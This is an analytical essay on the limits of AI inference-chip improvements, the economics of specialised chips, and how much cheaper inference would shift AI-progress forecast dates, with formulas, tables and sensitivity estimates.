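Designers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more, to two bits and then one. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, a 4-bit number 16, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. To limit the loss of accuracy, chips store a shared scale for each small group of numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. With the same scale, a 2-bit number would take 2.5 bits, so moving from four bits to two would reduce storage by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

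Reducing the energy used by arithmetic also saves less than it used to. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that a 4-bit multiply-add takes 10 femtojoules, while fetching its data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much (Computer Weekly, *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, 2026). If a chip fetches a weight once and uses it for 200 users, the fetch adds about 50 femtojoules to each multiply-add. Arithmetic that used no energy would then cut the total by only about a sixth. Shorter numbers still reduce the bytes a chip has to read, but that saving ends when no more bits can be removed.

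SRAM is close to a different limit, which is how small its cells can be made. TSMC's densest SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nanometres to 0.021 at 5, then stayed the same size in the main version of its 3-nanometre process. At 2 nanometres it is about 0.0175. The cells are hard to shrink because each holds its bit in two small circuits that must match closely, and random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors get smaller. Designers could shrink many logic circuits by using fewer of the silicon fins that carry current, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one per transistor.

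The on-chip memory (SRAM) on Cerebras's wafer rose from 18 gigabytes at 16 nanometres to 40 at 7, but only to 44 at 5. Its newest system uses the same 5-nanometre wafer, so a large model still needs as many wafers as before. Unless designers stack SRAM in layers, chips that depend on it will gain little capacity from new manufacturing processes.

### Gains that could recur

Data movement offers more room for improvement. Dally says that most of the energy used to read DRAM goes into moving the data to the GPU, and that stacking DRAM on top of the GPU could provide ten times the bandwidth for the same power. At 49% a year, a tenfold gain is almost six years of progress. But designers can do this only once, because stacking leaves almost no distance to remove. Further gains would have to come from more layers or denser connections. DRAM also holds its data less reliably when a hot processor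 sits beneath it.

Optical links would let designers closely connect more chips than copper wires allow. How much that helps depends on the size of the model. In a 72-GPU rack, a trillion weights at 4 bits take up only 7 of the 288 gigabytes on each GPU, so spreading them over ten times as many GPUs would free almost no memory for caches. With 10 trillion weights, each GPU in the rack holds 69 gigabytes of them, and the larger group would increase the cache space on each GPU by 29%. The gain could therefore recur if models keep growing.

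Nvidia is also testing simpler routers that would bring the delay in a router below 50 nanoseconds but halve the speed of each link, from 400 to 200 gigabits a second. Dally thinks fairly large models could then run at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens a second. Light travels about 10 metres through fibre in 50 nanoseconds, so once routers are that fast, the distance between chips becomes a large part of the delay.

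Designing models and chips together is the gain most likely to repeat, because researchers keep changing the models. Wider attention heads would fill more of the TPU v7's grid. Dally also sees a large opportunity in sparsity, which means skipping calculations that hardly affect the output. He warns that high sparsity breaks up the regular patterns that make GPUs efficient, which might favour a chip built around one particular pattern. But many changes to models help GPUs as well. Kimi K2.6's small KV cache, for example, saves memory on any chip.

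### AI-assisted chip design

Even if each kind of improvement runs out, AI could help engineers find new kinds faster. Jeff Dean writes in *A Sketch of How to Move Towards an End-to-End AI-Automated Chip Design* that a custom chip can take hundreds of person-years over one to two years before manufacturing begins, so companies build specialised chips only in a limited set of cases. In 2025, according to DIGITIMES, he said Google wanted to cut chip development from two years or more to between six and nine months.

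Engineers assemble chips from small circuits called standard cells. According to Nvidia, moving a library of up to 3,000 cells to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports the company's claim that a reinforcement learning system now does it overnight on one GPU. Dally also says AI has produced some circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs.

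The saving is small compared with the whole job. Eight engineers working for ten months amounts to less than seven person-years, and a new chip can require hundreds. Dally says AI is still a long way from designing a processor on its own, and that the slowest part is verification, in which engineers check that the design works.

These are Nvidia's descriptions of its own tools, and apparently no one has tested them independently. Outsiders have examined Google's work on chip layout more closely. Discover Magazine's *AI Designs Computer Chips for More Powerful AI* describes Google's claim that its system arranged a chip's components in about six hours, compared with several weeks for human engineers. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older algorithms usually did as well or better. Google replied that the researchers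 had skipped the system's pre-training and given it too little computing power. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, although Google uses the system for its own TPUs.

Faster design also leaves manufacturing time unchanged. OpenAI has promised the first deployment of Jalapeño about 13 months after its design was finished. If design takes 18 months, the whole process takes 31. Cutting design to six to nine months would shorten the whole process by about a third, to 19 to 22 months. Companies already develop overlapping generations of chips, so new chips might not appear more often, but designers could choose features based on more recent knowledge of what models need.

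### The chip feedback loop and its ceiling

If AI improves chips and better chips improve AI, the gains could accelerate. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this chip-technology loop from a software loop, in which AI writes better AI software, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. The paper describes three possible intelligence explosions. One needs only the software loop, another adds the chip-technology loop, and the largest uses all three.

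Each cycle of the chip-technology loop is slow because a new design must be manufactured before any AI can run on it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and argues that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. The chip loop is far from meeting that condition, since more than a year passes between a finished design and its deployment, but it could still raise the growth rate.

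Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far the loop could go, in a note they describe as rough. They measure chip technology in operations per joule and put today's chips at about 10¹³. Citing Epoch AI, they say the current kind of chip technology could improve about 200-fold. For the longer term they use Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which allows 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At about 10 erasures per operation, this gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 6.5 factors of ten above today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed that ceiling.

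Jalapeño's peak 4-bit speed and rated power imply about 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Dally's figure of 10 femtojoules per multiply-add implies 2 × 10¹⁴ for the arithmetic alone. If Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits are about as efficient as Nvidia's, roughly nine-tenths of its power goes to other things, mostly data movement and control. Reducing that overhead through better design could improve efficiency by at most a factor of ten. The rest of the 200-fold gain would have to come from better transistors or arithmetic that uses less energy.

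Physical limits are too distant to settle the question soon. If efficiency improved by 49% a year, the 200-fold gain left before those limits would last 13 years. If each yearly generation of chips also added a factor of 1.5, that gain would be used up in less than seven.

### Obsolescence

Chip designers have to guess what models will look like years ahead. Jeff Dean and David Patterson advised them to look at least five years ahead, allowing two for design and three for deployment, according to *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean’s ML System Architecture Blueprint* (2018). TeamDay's *Jeff Dean*, a summary of a more recent interview, gives a range of 2.5 to 6 years. Google hedges by adding small features that might prove useful and that waste only a little chip area if they don't.

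A chip built for one type of network risks losing its purpose when another type replaces it. In July 2016, multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, made up 61% of the first TPU's workload, and LSTMs, which process sequences, made up 29%. Google researchers introduced the transformer a year later. A chip that could run only LSTMs would have lost much of its purpose within its working life, but the TPU could run any network built on matrix multiplication. Transformers have lasted nine years, longer than it takes to design and deploy a chip. Their internal details change every year or two, and laboratories often replace individual models within months.

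A chip with one model's weights wired in is therefore the riskiest case. Suppose a company could instead spend *P* on GPUs that last *T* months. The model stays in use for *u* months after the special chips arrive. Using the GPUs for that time costs *P* × *u*/*T*, and the company can then give them other work. Special chips that do the same work cost *P*/*s*, where *s* is the saving factor, plus a fixed design cost *F*, and are worthless afterwards. They pay off if:

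*u/T − 1/s > F/P*

The table assumes that GPUs last 36 months, the company uses the model for 18 months after finishing it, and the design cost is a tenth of the GPU budget.

| Months from finished model to working chips | Months of use | Saving factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 |

The formula ignores electricity and spreads the cost of a GPU evenly over its life. Correcting either would probably help the special chip a little. A chip that runs any transformer has a much easier target to meet, needing 28 months of useful work if its saving factor is 1.5 and its design cost is the same.

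AI-assisted design would lower *F*, but even if design were free, *s* would have to exceed *T*/*u*, which is 3 in the table's middle row. Shortening the delay matters more for a chip tied to one model. Rapid progress in general-purpose chips also raises the saving a specialised chip needs. A study quoted in the forum thread *Specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips* estimated that, for a market of about 83,000 processors, a specialised chip had to be 100 times as fast to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013.

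Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that companies prefer to build specialised chips for stable, well-understood tasks, where design gains diminish. If model architectures keep changing, designers have more new gains to find but less time to earn back the cost of each chip before it becomes obsolete.

### What the next two generations could show

The TPU 8i and Jalapeño are good starting points for testing whether the saving repeats, because they were designed for language-model inference. The test would compare how many tokens per dollar they and their next two successors produce with the same model, precision, context length and speed per user. It should use production costs rather than prices, so that a change in a supplier's margin doesn't look like a better design.

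Suppose the first chips have a 1.5-fold advantage over today's GPUs and two successors follow at one-year intervals. If that advantage is a one-time level shift and growth continues at 49% a year, the second successor will produce 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as today's GPUs. If each successor also adds another factor of 1.5, it will produce 7.5 times as many. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the trend widens these predictions to 2.8–4.1 and 6.2–9.3, which still don't overlap.

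A single generation would be weaker evidence, because ordinary progress is uneven, as the jump with Blackwell showed. Comparing each chip only with the GPUs of its own year could also mislead. If Nvidia copied every improvement, the inference chips' lead would stay the same or shrink even as the industry's compute grew faster.

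## How far cheaper inference would move a forecast

A one-time saving on inference brings a forecast date forward by the time ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same extra compute. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, doubling it once brings the date forward by only six months. The shift depends on how much cheaper inference becomes, what share of the developer's spending goes on it, and how fast the developer's compute is growing. The cost per token probably falls by a factor of between 1 and 2 for most work, with 1.5 as a middle value. The share of spending that goes on inference is harder to estimate, because much of the inference that developers run is not for customers.

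### How developers divide their compute

Company accounts show the customer-serving part of inference most clearly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion, or 26% of the total, on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the research half at about $8 billion, or some 900,000 H100-equivalents.

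The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. The figures probably leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI couldn't have switched that compute to research, so the omission matters little here.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Serving took about 40% of its compute spending in 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the share at no more than 27% for the first half of 2026, when the company spent $8.95 billion on compute. Free users may account for another 7%. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That internal use is also inference, but the filing doesn't report it separately.

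Most research compute spending goes on work other than the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. They found 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Some of that work is inference, but no company has said how much.

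### Inference inside the research budget

AI 2027's compute forecast is the most detailed attempt to break down compute by use. Dean estimated the leading company's split for each year from 2024 to 2027, and called the result a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The table gives percentages of total compute, with his figure for training runs split into pre-training and post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning.

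| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | Could inference chips do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 13 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 22 | Yes |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Monitoring AI output | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Post-training | 16 | 24 | 19 | The rollouts |
| Pre-training | 24 | 16 | 1 | No |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 35 | Some of it |

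Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another, so producing it is ordinary inference. It can take a lot of compute because developers discard most of it. Dean guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated about sixteen tokens for every one the company kept.

The four rows marked "yes" add up to 54% for 2026. If rollouts are 50–70% of post-training, the total rises to 66–71%. By late 2027 this total falls to 55–58%, plus whatever part of the experiments consists of generating text.

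The reported spending doesn't fit this table well. Dean expected customers to take 30% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and they took about half. He also gave experiments only 4% in 2024. Denain and Wu's finding suggests a much larger share, though they count synthetic data with experiments and Dean doesn't. If experiments take more compute than he assumed, the inference share depends heavily on what they test. Testing a new pre-training method needs almost no inference, while testing a new reinforcement learning method consists mostly of rollouts, which are inference.

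### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model generates a batch of rollouts, a checker or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch. Generating rollouts is mostly decode, the same work a chip does when answering customers, but accountants record the cost as research.

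In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collected earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in a training step. In their own tests, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens and predicts that the share will grow as models learn from longer tasks.

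These are shares of time, and some of that time is wasted because attempts vary greatly in length and, in the simplest arrangement, the whole system waits for the longest one. A chip that generates each token faster shortens the wait, while one that is only cheaper per token lowers the cost of waiting. *SortedRL* reports that the rollouts in one step take 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Rollouts for 1,000 such steps would take about two weeks, so halving their time would save about a week.

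### Running rollouts on separate chips

Developers already run rollouts and training on different hardware. *RollArt* (2025) describes systems that train on Nvidia's H800, which does arithmetic faster, and generate rollouts on its H20, which is better suited to memory-bound work. In a test setup in *OrchestrRL* (2026), 40 of 72 GPUs (56%) generated rollouts and the other 32 were used for training.

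The savings can come from ordinary chips. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, trained on H800s and spread the rollouts over H800s and two cheaper accelerators, the A910X and BI-V150. At the hourly costs they list, the H800 provides slightly more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than either cheaper chip. But compared with the H800, the A910X provides 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar and the BI-V150 2.2 times. These ratios are a rough upper bound on the saving on decode, because actual throughput falls short of what bandwidth allows and the BI-V150 slows down as contexts grow.

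Separating the two jobs means that new weights must be copied to the rollout chips after every training step, which serving customers doesn't require. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes the common method, in which the training and rollout chips all stop while new weights overwrite the old ones, so every chip has to wait for the slowest rollout chip. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that copying 27 gigabytes of weights took only 0.019 seconds, less than 0.2% of the step, over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Inference chips from another company would normally have to use a slower network. A single 400-gigabit link would need about half a second to copy the same weights, which is about 5% of a ten-second step but less than 0.1% of a 15-minute one.

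Developers can avoid most of the waiting by letting rollouts continue during training. The rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the model, and if they get too old, training becomes less reliable. *What Broke & Why* also found that this overlap cut reinforcement learning time by 25% to 50%, which is less than the three- to fivefold speedup commonly claimed.

Numerical mismatch is probably harder to remove. Common training methods divide the probability that the updated model gives each token by the probability the model gave it when generating it. If the weights haven't changed, this ratio should be exactly 1. But if the rollout chip calculated 0.50 and the training chip calculates 0.48 from identical weights, the ratio is 0.96, and the training method adjusts as though the model had changed. Gholipour and colleagues trace such differences to numerical precision and software.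 Developers can recalculate the probabilities on the training hardware, but the attempts still come from a slightly different model. A rollout chip that gets its saving from 4-bit arithmetic would tend to increase the mismatch.

None of these problems seems serious enough to keep rollouts on training chips, although each takes something off the saving.

### Turning a saving into months

Let *s* be the share of a developer's compute spending that goes on inference, and let new chips make that inference *k* times cheaper. Work that used to cost one dollar now costs 1 − *s* for the part that hasn't changed and *s*/*k* for the inference. If the developer keeps the same mix of work, the old budget now buys *m* times as much of everything:

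*m = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)*

If the developer's compute was going to grow *G*-fold a year anyway, growth alone would have supplied that increase after some time. The date moves forward by that time:

*shift in years = ln(m) / ln(G)*

If half of spending goes to inference, the chips cut inference costs to a third, and compute quadruples each year, then *m* is 1.5 and the shift is 3.5 months. Many forecasts use effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year on top of the fourfold growth in hardware, *G* is 12 and the same chips shift the forecast by only two months. The developer gains as much compute in both cases, but faster growth would have produced that gain sooner without the chips.

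The first formula describes a pattern that engineers already see in practice. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an experiment in which rollouts became 1.77 times as fast but the whole training step only 1.41 times as fast. Rollouts had taken about two-thirds of the step, and the rest took as long as before, so the formula also gives 1.41.

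The developer might instead keep the amount of inference the same and spend all the savings on research and training. If inference takes half of spending and its cost falls to a third, the research and training budget grows from 50% of the total to 83%, or 1.67-fold. With fourfold annual growth in compute, this brings the forecast date forward by 4.4 months.

Under either assumption, even if inference became free, *m* could not exceed 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 when inference is half of spending. That is equivalent to six months of fourfold annual growth. No inference chip could give this developer a larger gain unless it shifted more of its work to inference.

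### If the growth rate rises

A chip family that keeps improving faster than GPUs would move the date further. Compute that grows fourfold a year takes 5.0 years to increase a thousandfold. If better chips add another factor of 1.3 every year, compute grows 5.2-fold a year and reaches the same increase in 4.2 years, more than nine months sooner. The difference would double for a millionfold increase.

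Inference chips alone could not sustain an extra 1.3-fold growth per year for long. If half of spending goes to inference, then for the whole budget to buy 1.3 times as much in the first year, inference must become 1.9 times cheaper relative to the trend. By the end of the second year, it must be 5.5 times cheaper. In the third year, the budget would need to buy 2.2 times as much, but even free inference would only double what it buys. A lasting increase in growth would therefore require training chips to improve faster as well, or inference to take over more of the work that produces better models.

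### With inputs from the evidence

The threefold saving in these examples is higher than independent tests support. With *k* at 1.5, half of spending going to inference, and fourfold growth, *m* is 1.2 and the date moves by 1.6 months. The next table starts from that case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value with least effect | Shift | Value with most effect | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
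| Saving on inference, *k* | 1 | 0 months | 2 | 2.5 months |
| Share spent on inference, *s* | 27% | 0.8 months | 70% | 2.3 months |
| Yearly growth, *G* | 12-fold | 0.9 months | 2.5-fold | 2.4 months |

The lower share is Anthropic's spending on paying customers in early 2026, and the higher one is close to the total for 2026 in Dean's table. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Dean projected 3.4-fold growth for the leading company. The lowest growth rate, 2.5-fold, is the recent rate for new AI computing capacity worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic would slow to about that rate once they could no longer take supply from others. Epoch AI estimates that, even with better chips, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year to sustain fourfold growth.

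The assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year, which makes the highest growth rate 12-fold, is the least certain part of the table. It matches the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues derived from token prices, but they measured the cost of running models, and training could be improving at a different rate. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the top of their range, *G* would be 40 and the shift would be about 18 days.

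Across these ranges, the saving per token matters most, mainly because it might be zero. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, costs about as much per token as the Nvidia chips it will compete with. The share of spending that goes to inference and the growth rate of compute matter about equally. With all three inputs at their most favourable values, the forecast shifts by 5.6 months. A shift of close to a year would require chips that match Dean's imagined inference chip and make inference six times cheaper, with 70% of spending on inference and compute growing only 2.5-fold.

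The shift could also be large if all kinds of progress slowed sharply. Europe 2031 forecasts that world compute will be growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031. At that rate, a 1.2-fold gain would shift the forecast by almost ten months if algorithms had also stopped improving, but by less than two months if they were still improving threefold a year.

### How developers would spend the savings

The estimate of 1.6 months assumes that the developer spreads the saving across every kind of compute. If it spends the whole saving on research and training, the shift becomes 2.5 months. The shift is larger still if the saving goes only to final training runs. In 2024, a 1.5-fold saving would have cut OpenAI's inference bill by $600 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs. Adding the $600 million to those runs would have more than doubled spending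 on them, a gain of about seven months at fourfold annual growth.

But OpenAI could have done that without any new chip, by moving 13% of its other research spending into final runs. It presumably kept the money in experiments because it expected to learn more from them. A forecaster who credits the chip with seven months is mostly counting the effect of a spending shift that the company had already decided against.

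A shortage of compute for experiments similarly makes extra AI researchers less useful, as several models of automated research assume, but makes the money saved on running them more valuable. In Dean's table for late 2027, experiments take 35% of compute, and serving, synthetic data, AI researchers and monitoring take 45%. Cutting the cost of those four uses 1.5-fold would free 15% of the budget. Spending all of that on experiments would increase their compute 1.43-fold, equal to about three months of growth at fourfold a year. The developer gets this gain only if it can buy more chips that run the experiments.

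The extra revenue from cheaper inference could move the forecast more than the direct saving. According to its filing, Anthropic has more customer demand than its compute can serve. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue. Chips that produced 1.5 times as many tokens for the same money would have let it serve 50% more demand. If it had sold all of that at the same prices, it would have taken in another $8.1 billion, or about $6.6 billion after partner fees and marketing at the current rate. The $6.6 billion is three-quarters of its compute bill for the period. Spending it on compute would bring the forecast date forward by nearly five months at fourfold growth, compared with 0.8 months from the direct saving.

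That calculation is an optimistic estimate of the chips' effect. Prices would probably fall if Anthropic's competitors had the same hardware, and more money helps only if there are more chips to buy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an August 2026 case study of Anthropic which concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If a developer can already raise the money for every chip it can get, extra revenue would add little to its compute.

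### Supply, contracts and savings already in the forecast

The formula assumes a developer can always buy more compute. While high-bandwidth memory is scarce, a cheaper chip that uses just as much of it would mostly let one developer outbid another. The leading developer's date might still move earlier if it bought memory that would otherwise have gone to its competitors.

Long contracts would delay the effect. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion of computing deals in Anthropic's filing, some of which run to 2036. Anthropic can't leave its largest TPU contracts or its contract with Amazon unless the supplier breaches them. A better chip that appears in 2027 could compete only for capacity that Anthropic hasn't already committed to buy. Fast growth makes this less of an obstacle, since a company that quadruples its compute in a year adds three-quarters of its final capacity during that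 year. But Anthropic has already contracted for much of its growth over the next few years.

Those contracts also show how double counting can arise for a single company. Anthropic already runs on TPUs and Trainium as well as GPUs, so its present costs reflect some of the saving from custom chips. A forecast may also include some of the gain already. AI 2027 raised the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 by 9%, mostly to account for inference chips. If *m* is 1.2, that adjustment covers almost half of the shift, leaving less than a month to add to the forecast.

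### Compared with the disagreement among forecasters

A shift of one or two months is smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute developers have today. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If compute grows fourfold a year, growing from the low end to the high end takes nearly five months. Google DeepMind's interval, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, spans about eight months of growth.

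Forecasters disagree much more about how much compute advanced AI will need. If one expects a capability to require ten times as much training compute as another does, their dates differ by 20 months if *G* is 4, or by 11 months if *G* is 12. Forecasters often disagree by several factors of ten because nobody can directly measure the requirement in advance.

Published dates differ even more. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Two years later she moved her own estimate to about 2040, a revision about 75 times as large as the 1.6-month shift. AI 2027 puts its superhuman coder in early 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year. Part of the gap between those dates and Cotra's comes from different definitions, but even a few years of real disagreement would far exceed the largest shift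 in the sensitivity table.

In the AI 2027 scenario, cheaper inference would save less than a month or two once AI speeds up research. By the second quarter of 2027, research runs ten times as fast as it would without AI. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a 1.2-fold gain in compute at that point would be worth about five days, which is short even compared with the quarter or two between major milestones.
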